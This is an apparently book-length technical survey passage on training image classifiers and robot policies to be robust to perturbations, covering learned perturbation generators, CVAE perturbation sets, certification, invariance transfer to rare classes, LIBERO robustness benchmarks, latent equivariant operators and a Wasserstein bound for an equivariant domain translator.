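The gains are large when the two datasets look alike. Changing the background colour is also one of the simplest perturbations, and takes only a few lines of code. When Robey applied the digit generator to clothing, it blurred some details and left artefacts, but accuracy still rose by 12 points.

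In the snow experiment, reusing the ImageNet generator lost more than half of the benefit of training a generator on CURE-TSR's own snowy images. With the CURE-TSR generator, MRT reached 74.0%, a gain of 22 points over standard training. With the ImageNet generator, it gained 7.4 points. MDA kept somewhat more of its gain (10.2 points out of 22.5). Either the ImageNet generator worked poorly on small pictures of signs, or the snow in ImageNet-C looks different from the snow in CURE-TSR, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

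A reused generator can also fail on a closely related change. The brightness generator trained on German traffic signs added about 25 points on darkened signs in CURE-TSR. In the thesis, Robey applied a brightness generator from the same German dataset to overexposed signs. Standard training scored 66.0%, and the random methods gained almost nothing, scoring between 65.9% and 66.6%, while MAT reached 72.8%. Zhu and colleagues later tested the method across a much larger gap between datasets.

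Generators can also work in sequence. Robey and colleagues trained one generator to raise brightness and another to raise contrast, then applied one after the other. Neither the generators nor the classifier had trained on pictures with both changes. On pictures of house numbers with high brightness and high contrast, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.2%. On ImageNet pictures with both altered contrast and fog, it rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, a clear gain but still poor accuracy. This method is useful when a designer has separate examples of two conditions and expects them to occur together.

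### Learned perturbation sets

It is hard to tell whether a generator trained on unmatched images has learned the right perturbation, because there is no correct answer to compare its output with. Paired images provide one, and Wong and Kolter used them to train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks.

During training, an encoder receives both images of a pair and produces a range of plausible codes z for the change between them. A decoder g is trained to reproduce the perturbed image from the original and one of these codes. A third network, the prior, receives only the original and predicts which codes are likely. The loss combines the decoder's error with a penalty on the difference between the encoder's codes and the prior's. The penalty is meant to make the prior's codes work as well as the encoder's, because the encoder can't be used later, when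 there is no perturbed image.

The learned perturbation set of an image x is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + u·σ(x), ‖u‖ ≤ r }

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and spread that the prior predicts. Every u inside a ball of radius r gives one perturbed version of x. Wong and Kolter set r just large enough to include the encoder's central code for every pair in a validation set.

They require a good set to have two properties. The first, the necessary subset property, is that for a real pair (x, x̃) the set should contain an image very close to x̃. Without it, a classifier could withstand everything in the set and still fail on real perturbations. The second, sufficient likelihood, is that real perturbed images should have a high probability under random sampling from the set. This matters for augmentation, which relies on typical samples rather than the worst one.

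Wong and Kolter prove that a CVAE has both properties if its training loss is low enough. The guarantee for random draws is much weaker than the one for the closest image, because its bound grows exponentially with the mismatch between encoder and prior. The designer can also measure both properties on test pairs, and so doesn't have to rely on the theorem.

Neither property keeps unwanted images out of the set. A decoder that is accurate on average can still produce strange images for a few codes, and a search for the most damaging code may well find those codes. Wong and Kolter accept this because they would rather defend against too much than too little. However, an image in the set might no longer show the object in its label, and so not be a perturbation.

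### Results on corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained a CVAE on 12 of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. They used it to train classifiers, which they tested on the 12 corruptions and on three held-out ones: Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The last column gives accuracy under attack, when a search picks the most damaging code within a radius that covers half of the real corruptions.

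| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| On the corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| On random draws from the CVAE | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
| On the CVAE's worst cases | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

Training with the CVAE scored about 3 to 5 points higher on every ordinary test than training directly on the corrupted images the CVAE had learned from. A plausible reason is that the CVAE produces more varied corruptions. For example, it can produce images partway between fog and blur, while the original data contain only the 12 separate types.

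The held-out corruptions are a weaker test than they seem. Gaussian blur is similar to several blurs among the 12 training corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues' closeness account would also predict good results on it. AugMix reached 82.9% on the three held-out corruptions without training on any of the 12, even though Wong and Kolter could not reproduce its published accuracy. Training directly on the 12 scored only about 2 points higher.

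The column for accuracy under attack favours the CVAE methods, because the same CVAE defines the attack and supplies the training images. Wong and Kolter call the other methods' lower scores unsurprising. Comparing the two CVAE methods with each other is fairer. Training on the worst cases raised accuracy under attack by only 2.8 points at this radius, but by 12.2 points (from 43.4% to 55.6%) at a larger radius that covers three quarters of the corruptions. It made almost no difference to ordinary accuracy.

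Corruptions have formulas, so they only stand in for the real problem of learning perturbations that have none. Changes in lighting are closer to that problem. Wong and Kolter used a collection of about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights, and trained networks to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. On new scenes, a network trained under one fixed light labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly. Training on the real photographs under all the lights raised this to 45.2%, while training on the CVAE's worst cases raised it only to 41.7%. Training on the CVAE's worst cases did better when the test lighting came from a worst-case search over the CVAE's full set, with 35.4% of pixels correct compared with 27.1% after training on the real photographs.

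A generator may add little to ordinary accuracy if the designer already has transformed pairs from the target data. It is more useful for worst-case protection, or when the pairs come from other data.

### Proofs over a learned set

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no code within a given distance changes the classifier's answer. A search for damaging codes can't guarantee this because it can miss some. Wong and Kolter obtained certificates by randomised smoothing, a method originally for pixel noise. They added random noise to the code thousands of times, decoded each result, classified it and took the most common answer. The larger the majority, the further a code can move without changing that answer. Because the method estimates the majority from 10,000 samples, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

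With the strongest noise tested, 39.4% of CIFAR-10 test images could be certified at the radius covering half of the corruptions, and none at the radius covering three quarters. This noise also lowered accuracy below that of standard training, to 86.7% on clean images and 65.0% on the held-out corruptions. The smaller radii are still useful in practice because corruptions lie at different distances. Defocus blur and JPEG compression lie mostly within the certified range, while snow, frost and fog lie outside it.

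*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives proofs that do not depend on sampling. The method joins the generator and the classifier into one network that takes a code and returns a label. A verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, then checks whether every code in the ball leads to the correct label. This work is also a chapter of Robey's thesis.

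Verification is difficult because image generators usually end in an S-shaped function, which squeezes any number into the range of valid pixel values. Curves are hard to verify directly, so verifiers enclose the curve between straight lines and check the whole enclosed region. If the label is correct throughout the region, the proof is complete. If not, the failure may lie at a point off the curve, which the real network can never reach. Earlier methods stopped there, but Wu and colleagues check whether the failure is real and, if it isn't, tighten the lines around that point and try again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method proved more robustness than existing verifiers could for learned versions of changes such as blur, brightness and fog. Classifiers trained to account for the shift had significantly higher certified robustness.

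Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is only as reliable as the generator. When a proof fails, the verifier returns a specific image, and a person can judge whether the classifier made a mistake or the image is unrealistic. It is harder to notice when the generator leaves out realistic images. If it cannot produce dense fog, for example, the proof may succeed even though the classifier still makes mistakes in dense fog.

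### Examples and expressive power

Everything in this approach starts from examples of the perturbation. They need not be numerous for simple changes. When Wong and Kolter taught a CVAE to rotate, resize and shift MNIST digits, one altered copy of each digit worked about as well as an unlimited supply. (That was still some 59,000 pairs.)

The examples can also come from differences between data sources. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, considered microscope images of cells from several hospitals, whose stains and colours vary. They trained a generator to translate images between the hospitals in the training set, and then trained the classifier for accuracy under the constraint

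f(x) = f( G(x, e) ) for every hospital e

This amounts to requiring a robustness loss of zero. They report gains of up to 30 points over earlier methods on benchmarks that test on sources absent from training. The theory assumes that a single G describes every hospital, including new ones, but the generator learns only from the training hospitals, so it may not be able to reproduce a very different stain.

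The generator must also be able to produce the perturbation. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one generator at eight points during its training and used each to train classifiers. Robustness rose as the generator improved. The earliest copy produced noise, and the classifier trained with it was no more robust than one from standard training.

More training does not help if the network's design is unsuitable, and choosing a design takes some knowledge of the perturbation. For the rotated digits, Wong and Kolter added modules to the network that rotate and shift an image. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, they chose a network that keeps the image at full resolution, because the corruptions act locally. In both cases they knew what sort of change to expect, even though they could not write down each perturbed image.

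Changes in viewpoint would be much harder to generate, because the model would have to produce parts of the object that the picture hides. Snow, blur, lighting and the rotation of a flat digit alter only the parts that are already visible.

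## Whether robustness reaches classes, tasks and transformations that training left out

A training set often includes a perturbation in only some of the cases where it can occur. A traffic sign dataset may show common signs in many kinds of weather but a rare sign in only a few photographs from one sunny afternoon. If a network learned from the common signs to ignore weather in general, it would also recognise the rare sign in rain. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer between image classes, between robot tasks, and from small amounts of a transformation to larger ones.

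### Common and rare classes

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, measured how far invariance carries over from large classes to small ones. They made three versions of Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each character by a random angle in the first version, replaced the black background with a random dark shade in the second, and thickened or thinned the strokes in the third. Each training image received one random setting that stayed fixed throughout training, whereas data augmentation would have drawn a new setting every time the network saw the image.

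The perturbations work the same way on every character, but the number of examples per character differs greatly. Zhou and colleagues put the classes in a random order and deleted images until the set was long-tailed, with many examples in a few classes and very few in most. The largest class kept 4,828 training images and the smallest kept 5, out of 7,864 in total. They repeated this with 30 random orders so that the results would not depend on which characters were common.

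They measured invariance with the expected KL divergence, or eKLD:

eKLD = E[ D_KL( P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x̃) ) ]

Here P(·|x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the 49 classes for image x, and x̃ is a perturbed version of x. The KL divergence between two lists p and q is the sum of p_j log(p_j / q_j) over all classes j. It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The eKLD is therefore a robustness loss with the KL divergence as ℓ, and a lower value means more invariance. The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the earlier bound on the error rate does not apply to it directly. Zhou and colleagues computed the eKLD separately for each class, on test images.

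For all three perturbations, invariance fell as the classes got smaller. A network trained on thousands of rotated examples of a common character gave fairly stable answers when that character was rotated, but its answers for a rare character changed much more. The pattern was the same for two network designs.

A standard remedy for unbalanced classes is to show the rare ones more often. Zhou and colleagues tried delayed resampling, which trains normally at first and later samples every class equally often. This improved invariance somewhat, but the network remained much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. Resampling repeats the same five pictures of a rare character but adds no new rotations of them.

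Small classes also contain fewer different handwritten characters, which might explain the result regardless of rotation. To check this, Zhou and colleagues built sets in which every class started from five original images, and they enlarged some classes by adding more perturbed copies of those five. The same trend appeared, so the number of originals cannot be the main cause, and they attribute the trend to the variety of transformations seen. The larger classes still had more images in total, so this control alone doesn't separate variety from frequency. However, evening out the frequency by resampling did not remove the gap.

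Zhou and colleagues leave open why networks transfer invariance so poorly. Part of the reason may be that standard training doesn't require it. The loss penalises wrong labels on the training images, and a network can keep the loss low by recognising every rotation of a common character but only five particular pictures of a rare one.

### Giving rare classes the variation of common ones

The large classes contain the information that the small ones lack. Zhou and colleagues propose generative invariance transfer (GIT), which extracts this information with a perturbation generator and applies it to the small classes. Like Robey and colleagues, they use MUNIT, but they give it the same collection of images twice instead of two different collections, so it learns to turn an image into a plausible variant of itself. The generator never receives the class label, which encourages it to learn changes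 that suit any class.

During classifier training, GIT replaces about half the images in each batch with generated variants and keeps their labels. It usually does this only for classes below a size limit, such as 25 images for traffic signs or 500 for CIFAR-10, because the generated images are of lower quality than real ones. On the large classes, which already have plenty of real variety, GIT made the network less invariant.

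The table gives accuracy averaged equally over all classes. Every column uses delayed resampling. LDAM is a loss function designed for unbalanced classes.

| Long-tailed dataset | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss with GIT | LDAM | LDAM with GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzushiji-49, backgrounds | 42.2% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| Kuzushiji-49, stroke thickness | 39.5% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.4% |
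| CIFAR-10 | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0% | 17.4% | 20.5% | 22.0% |

On the Kuzushiji sets, Zhou and colleagues compared GIT with augmentation by the true perturbation. For stroke thickness, GIT achieved about two thirds of the true perturbation's gain. For backgrounds, GIT did better than the true perturbation, which added only 2.0 points with the ordinary loss and 0.4 with LDAM. Most of GIT's gain on that set must therefore come from something other than invariance to the background. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator also learned natural variation in the original characters.

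The gain of almost 11 points on traffic signs is partly due to a weak baseline, since standard training without resampling scored 68.9%. It also depends on limiting GIT to classes below a certain size, since accuracy with the ordinary loss was only 66.2% when GIT altered images from every class.

On CIFAR, RandAugment, which applies random image operations from a designer's list and needs no generator, did about as well as GIT. It beat GIT with the ordinary loss (78.8% against 77.3% on CIFAR-10, and 45.5% against 42.7% on CIFAR-100) and was about a point behind with LDAM. GIT is more useful where nobody has a good list of operations.

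GIT brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, possibly because the generator failed to preserve the details that distinguish one species from another. Zhou and colleagues did not apply GIT to rotation, because they knew of no MUNIT-like model that had learned to rotate images. This gap matters little in practice, since rotation is easy to code, but it suggests that this type of generator is suited to changes in colour, texture and lighting, and that changes in an object's position or pose need another approach.

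### Robot tasks

Robot experiments test transfer between tasks. A robot policy is a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for the robot's arm. Many researchers test policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm handles objects on a table.

If somebody moves the bowl, the correct answer stays the same only in the sense that the same final state counts as success. The arm has to move differently, so a policy that gave the same output as before would fail. Moving the camera is a perturbation in the stricter sense, because the bowl and the stove have not moved and the same arm movement still works.

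*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark with 42 ways of altering LIBERO's tasks, also tests whether robustness learned on some tasks carries over to others. The experiment started with π0.5, a policy that had learned from human demonstrations, and trained it further on 800 successful runs under five kinds of perturbation. Each kind had one version set up before the run and another that occurred during it, and each version had ten runs on each of eight tasks. The training data also included 800 ordinary runs covering all 40 LIBERO tasks. The policy was then tested on perturbed versions of eight tasks for which it had seen no perturbed runs.

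The test tasks were therefore new only in their perturbed form. The experiment resembles the one with Japanese characters because the policy had learned the task and the perturbation separately and was tested on them together.

| Perturbation | π0.5 before | After further training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to be grasped is moved or turned | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Receiver (the place where the object goes) is moved or turned | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
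| Obstacle in the arm's path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Camera is moved or miscalibrated | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Robot arm is displaced | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% | 22.2 |

The developers conclude that robustness transferred well for the receiver and the robot arm but poorly for the camera. They argue that transfer is easier when the task's constraints stay stable and harder when the policy has to readjust the whole relation between its visual input and its movements.

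The gains do not support this explanation very well. Success with a moved receiver was high after training, but it had been almost as high before, so the new runs taught the policy little that carried over. The gain for the camera was six times the gain for the receiver and about equal to the gain for the robot arm. Training removed a smaller share of the failures for the camera (about 14%) than for the arm (about 61%), but the share was smallest for the receiver (about 8%). The developers also give no scores for the perturbed versions of the training tasks, so a low score on new tasks could mean that the policy learned to cope with a moved camera only on the training tasks, or that it never learned to cope at all.

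Transfer was clearest for obstacles, where success rose from a fifth of the runs to nearly all of them. Perhaps one change in behavior, such as taking a wider path, works for many tasks. A displaced camera would be harder to handle, since it changes where everything appears in the image.

### How much the camera result depends on the training data

Results from an earlier benchmark suggest the opposite about camera changes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered LIBERO in seven ways and trained the OpenVLA-OFT policy on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

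Several differences could explain why moved cameras were so much easier to handle here. Fei and colleagues collected about 4,000 runs with moved cameras, whereas the further training in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* included 160 such runs. They also trained and tested on the same tasks, and their training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees. The weak camera result in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* may therefore come from too little data as much as from the nature of the perturbation.

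Fei and colleagues' training runs covered six of the seven alterations. They included no changes to the robot's starting position, so this was in effect a held-out perturbation. Training on the other perturbations raised success on it from 21.7% to 30.3%. That gain is less than a quarter of the gain for the camera, and the policy still failed on more than two thirds of these tests.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* later tested the same improved policy on its own benchmark, and the policy's advantage disappeared. Averaged over all alterations made before the run, it succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the version without the extra training. With a moved or miscalibrated camera, it averaged about 10% over the four groups of tasks, compared with about 14% for the other version. Both benchmarks move the camera, but Fei and colleagues moved only the one that views the scene from outside, while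 *LIBERO-Pro2.0* can also disturb the calibration between cameras. Robustness to a moved camera on one benchmark thus barely predicted robustness to it on the other. Similarly, training with image distortions helped most on distortions close to those it included.

The choice of policy can matter more than training on additional perturbed runs. Cosmos Policy, which is built from a video-generation model, succeeded in 57.1% of the camera tests in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* without that training, almost three times the score of π0.5 after training.

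### When the correct movement changes

A perturbation that requires a different movement may be especially hard for a policy that has learned by imitation. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares π0.5 with a model trained without demonstrations. That model started as Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reads images and reasons in text, and was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each completed task. Both policies trained only on ordinary LIBERO tasks. The scores for π0.5 come from other researchers' tests.

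On ordinary LIBERO, π0.5 scored 96.9% and the reasoning model 74.4%. Both lost a similar amount on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees (11.2 points for π0.5 and 12.2 for the reasoning model). On LIBERO-Pro, a predecessor of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 fell to 20.8% and the reasoning model to 57.5% when the test swapped the positions of objects. π0.5 kept its lead when the test reworded the instruction or changed how the objects looked, changes that still allowed the old movement to work.

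Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. Their model works out each movement from the current picture, which takes several seconds per move, so it relies less on training examples with that particular arrangement. The size of the gap is uncertain, though. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded about 65% of the time when objects swapped places, so the result depends heavily on how a benchmark arranges the swap.

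### Combinations of perturbations

A model can also face familiar perturbations in new combinations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some such combinations sharply reduce success rates. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time when an object and its container had altered shapes and positions, and 92.5% of the time when objects had new colours, but only 12.5% when all these changes occurred together.

This result is probably less alarming than it looks. Five different policies all scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on that combination, close to the 12.5% a policy would score by completing only one of the test's eight tasks. A likely explanation is that the combined change made most of the tasks impossible or nearly so, for reasons unrelated to any policy's robustness. Fei and colleagues provide sounder evidence of a smaller effect. They ran one policy 2,000 times for each pair of perturbations and found that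 it consistently succeeded less often under both than it would have if the two effects were independent.

### Learning a transformation as an operation on features

A training set may instead include a perturbation for every class but only over a limited range, such as tilts of up to 72 degrees. A network usually works within that range and fails outside it. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, by Dinh and Deny, describes a way to extend the range. They train a network to represent one step of the transformation, which it can then repeat as often as necessary.

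Let T be one step, such as a rotation by 36 degrees, and let f be an encoder that turns an image into a list of features. The method looks for a matrix φ, called a latent operator, such that

f(T^k x) = φ^k f(x)

In words, rotating the image by k steps has the same effect on the features as multiplying them by φ k times. This is equivariance, with the transformation taking one form on images and another on features. Multiplying by the inverse of φ undoes a step:

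φ^(−k) f(T^k x) = f(x)

If φ is correct for one step of rotation, then applying it five times (φ^5) should be correct for a half turn, even if no training image was rotated that far.

Dinh and Deny tested this on blue MNIST digits placed on random black-and-white checkerboards. They left out the digit 9 because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. They divided the full circle into ten positions and trained on rotations of up to two steps in either direction. In separate experiments, they trained on shifts of up to 4 pixels and tested on shifts of up to 14 pixels, half the width of the image.

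At each training step, the method takes two versions of a digit, transformed by k₁ and k₂ steps, and undoes both transformations in the features:

Z₁ = φ^(−k₁) f(x₁) and Z₂ = φ^(−k₂) f(x₂)

The loss adds λ‖Z₁ − Z₂‖² to the classification loss on Z₁. This term is a form of consistency regularisation, applied after the network has undone the perturbation. When the network has to learn φ, a further term, ‖φ^N − I‖, encourages N applications of φ to leave the input unchanged (I is the identity matrix).

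The number of steps to undo is unknown for a test image, so the method tries every possible number. It compares each result with the features of 2,000 reference images that it has already brought to the standard position. It then keeps the number that gives the closest match and passes the corrected features to the classifier.

| Test images | No operator | Learned operator, steps inferred | Learned operator, steps given |
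|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 77.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| Rotated by 180 degrees | 25.6% | 86.7% | 95.7% |
| No vertical shift | 83.3% | 91.9% | 96.0% |
| Shifted vertically by 14 pixels | 16.7% | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| No horizontal shift | 89.5% | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| Shifted horizontally by 14 pixels | 28.3% | 71.7% | 83.7% |

Accuracy hardly fell when rotations and vertical shifts went beyond the range used in training. The network without an operator, trained on the same range of transformations, dropped to between 17% and 26% accuracy at the extremes.

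Equivariance can weaken away from the training data, as it did for horizontal shifts. Even when the test supplied the correct number of steps, accuracy fell by about 12 points at the largest shift, so an error in estimating the shift cannot explain this loss. After seven repetitions, the learned operator no longer matched the true transformation. Accuracy fell another 12 points when the number of steps had to be inferred. Dinh and Deny write that accuracy on shifted digits stays above 90% far outside the training range, but their table gives only 72–77% for the learned operator at the largest horizontal shifts. With their hand-designed operator, accuracy stayed at about 90% or more. Since horizontal and vertical shifts are nearly the same problem, learning the operator seems less reliable than using a fixed one.

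Dinh and Deny also trained the method on digits shifted either horizontally or vertically, then tested it on digits shifted in both directions. Its accuracy stayed high for most combinations, while the network without operators failed soon after the shifts left the training range. However, the method was given the size of both shifts, so this test measured only how well the operators undo a combined shift, not the harder task of recognising which shift has occurred.

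### What the operator needs to know

The method still uses considerable knowledge about the transformation, even though the designer doesn't have to write a formula for φ. Training needs the number of steps for each image, which a pair of photographs or video frames does not usually provide. It also assumes that the transformation repeats after a fixed number of steps. Dinh and Deny set N to 70 and say they didn't need to match it to the true period. But 70 is a multiple of both the 10 rotation positions and the 14 shift positions, so it fitted both cases exactly.

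Dinh and Deny acknowledge several other limits. No theory predicts how far beyond the training range an operator stays equivariant. A single linear layer was enough to encode in-plane rotations and shifts, but nobody knows how many layers a more complex transformation would need, or where in a network the operator should go. When the paper appeared in February 2026, nobody had shown that such methods work outside the training range on large, complex datasets.

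### Comparison with canonicalisation

Canonicalisation means undoing a transformation before classifying. The simplest form works on the image itself. For example, a program estimates that a digit is tilted by 108 degrees, rotates the image back, and passes it to a classifier trained only on upright digits. This works for any angle, as long as the estimate is right, but the designer must be able to write the rotation as code. Latent operators apply the same correction to features, so they can learn it from examples.

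Both versions depend on estimating the transformation correctly. In a further test on rotated digits, Dinh and Deny's search found the correct rotation for 71.5% of images when it had 2,000 reference images, and the classifier identified 87.0% of the digits correctly. With only 100 reference images, these figures fell to 54.2% and 76.1%. The classifier still identified many digits when the estimated rotation was wrong, possibly because some digits look similar after rotation, but supplying the correct rotation raised accuracy to 95.8%.

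Canonicalisation also requires a transformation that can be undone. In these experiments, any part of a shifted digit that crosses one edge of the picture reappears at the opposite edge, so nothing is lost. Heavy blur destroys detail and a new viewpoint hides parts of the object, so neither can be undone from the picture alone.

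## The equivariant domain translator and how it is trained

Video can show sides of an object that are not visible in a single photograph, but its frames may look very different from the target data. The method in *Learning Unforeseen Robustness from Out-of-distribution Data Using Equivariant Domain Translator* therefore passes both images in a source pair through a network called a domain translator, which makes them resemble the target data. The classifier then learns to give the same answer for both.

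The translated images don't have to show a recognisable object, because consistency training needs no labels. A photographed house number can become something with the colours and textures of a frog, as long as the two images in the pair still differ by the original perturbation. Style transfer, which makes a photograph look like a painting, uses similar networks but has to preserve what the photograph shows.

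### An upper bound on the robustness loss

Since the designer has no perturbed target images with which to measure the robustness loss L(f; P), Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on it that uses source pairs. Write φ for the translator (not the latent operator that had this symbol earlier) and φ#Q for the distribution of translated images, which come from drawing a source image u from Q and computing φ(u). For any φ,

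L(f; P) ≤ I₁ + I₂ + I₃

where

I₁ = E[ ℓ( f(φ(u)), f(φ(τ_t(u))) ) ]

I₂ = E[ ℓ( f(φ(τ_t(u))), f(τ_t(φ(u))) ) ]

I₃ = K · W₁(P, φ#Q)

The averages run over source images u and perturbation settings t.

I₁ is the model's inconsistency on translated pairs. I₂ compares the model's outputs on two versions of a source image, one perturbed and then translated, the other translated and then perturbed. An equivariant translator makes these two images identical, so I₂ is zero for every model. I₃ measures how far the distribution of translated images is from that of the target data, and is zero when the two match.

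W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, explained below. To define K, let r(x) be the robustness loss at a single image:

r(x) = E[ ℓ( f(x), f(τ_t(x)) ) ], averaged over t

The robustness loss r is Lipschitz with constant K, which means that |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all images x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their pixel values. K therefore limits how much the loss can change between similar images. The theorem uses the same K for all the models under consideration.

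The translator alone can remove I₂ and I₃, regardless of which model follows it. Zhu and colleagues therefore train it first, then freeze it and train the classifier to reduce I₁.

### The Wasserstein distance

Imagine two distributions P and R as two piles of sand of equal weight. A transport plan γ lists how much sand to move from each point x of the first pile to each point y of the second. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes the Wasserstein-1 distance informally as the lowest cost of such a move, where cost is the mass moved times the distance:

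W₁(P, R) = min over γ of E[ ‖x − y‖ ]

If half the sand lies at 10 and half at 12, and it has to end up at 10.5 and 11.5, every grain travels 0.5, so the distance is 0.5.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example that shows why this distance suits training. Two distributions are each spread evenly along a vertical line, and the lines are a distance θ apart. W₁ equals |θ|, so it falls steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another common measure of difference, is log 2 whenever θ is not zero, so its gradient can't guide training. At the start of training, translated house numbers and real photographs probably overlap about as little as the two lines do.

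The same distance has a second formula, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality:

W₁(P, R) = max over g of ( E_P[g(x)] − E_R[g(x)] )

Here g ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This turns the search over transport plans into a search over functions, which a neural network can carry out approximately.

### The proof

The loss on the left of the bound is the average of r(x) over the target data. The proof replaces the target data with translated images, then rewrites the result mostly in terms of quantities the designer can compute.

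For the replacement, take the cheapest transport plan between P and φ#Q. Whenever it moves sand from x to y, the definition of K gives r(x) − r(y) ≤ K‖x − y‖. Averaging over the whole plan gives

E_P[r(x)] ≤ E_φ#Q[r(x)] + K · W₁(P, φ#Q)

The last term is I₃. Zhu and colleagues cite the duality theorem here, but this step needs only the theorem's easy half, which the argument above proves.

The next step is a change of measure. Averaging r over translated images is the same as drawing source images, translating them and averaging r over the results:

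E_φ#Q[r(x)] = E_Q[r(φ(u))] = E[ ℓ( f(φ(u)), f(τ_t(φ(u))) ) ]

The expression on the right involves perturbing an image after translating it, which requires a formula for τ_t. The source pairs supply only images perturbed before translation, φ(τ_t(u)). The proof therefore uses the model's output on such an image, f(φ(τ_t(u))), as an intermediate point between the two outputs. Its distance from f(φ(u)) is I₁, and its distance from f(τ_t(φ(u))) is I₂. By the triangle inequality, the distance between f(φ(u)) and f(τ_t(φ(u))) is at most I₁ + I₂, which completes the proof.

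### A worked example

Let the inputs be single numbers. The source data are 0 and 1, the target data are 10 and 12, and the perturbation adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. The model is f(x) = x²/2, and ℓ is the absolute difference between two outputs.

At any x above 0.05, the two shifts change the output by 0.1x on average. The true robustness loss is therefore 1.1, the average of 1.0 and 1.2. Since r(x) grows by 0.1 for each unit of x, K is 0.1 for this model.

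| Translator | I₁ | I₂ | I₃ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(u) = 10 + 2u | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| φ(u) = 10.5 + u | 1.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| No translation, φ(u) = u | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The translator 10 + 2u matches the target data perfectly, sending 0 to 10 and 1 to 12, but it doubles every shift. The source pair 0 and 0.1 becomes 10 and 10.2, although the real perturbation would take 10 to 10.1. The doubled shifts raise I₁ to twice the true loss, and the mismatch between the two orders adds another 1.1. All of this slack comes from the triangle inequality, since the expression just before that step equals 1.1.

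The translator 10.5 + u leaves every shift unchanged. It sends the source points to 10.5 and 11.5, each 0.5 away from a target point, so I₃ is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In this example, a slightly inaccurate translator that preserves the perturbation gives a far better bound than an accurate one that distorts it.

The bound is tightest with no translation, but it is then useless for training. The source points are 10.5 away from the target points on average, so almost all of the bound comes from I₃, and training on source pairs reduces only I₁. Suppose training makes f constant for all x below 1.1 and leaves it unchanged above that. f is then consistent on every source pair and I₁ drops to zero, but the loss on the target data is still 1.1. The bound still holds because K rises from 0.1 to 0.65 at the bend in f, which raises I₃ to about 6.8.

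### Step one: training the translator

The translator's training objective contains one term for I₃ and one for I₂:

min over φ of W₁(P, φ#Q) + λ E[ ‖φ(τ_t(u)) − τ_t(φ(u))‖² ]

The second term, the equivariance penalty, is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. This form of the penalty requires that the designer can compute τ_t. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 1.

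For the first term they use a Wasserstein GAN. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains an image-producing network against a second network that judges its output. In the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, the judge is called the critic and plays the part of g in the duality formula. Training alternates between the two:

1. The critic gives each image a number. It learns to make the average for target images as high as possible compared with the average for translated images.
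2. After each update, the training program clips the critic's weights to a narrow range, from −0.01 to 0.01. This keeps the critic's Lipschitz constant bounded.
3. After several such updates (five in the original experiments), the translator takes a step that raises the critic's scores for translated images and lowers the equivariance penalty.

This step uses only unlabelled images. The translator is a fairly small network based on CycleGAN, an earlier image-translation system. Two layers shrink the image, two blocks process it, and two more layers enlarge it again.

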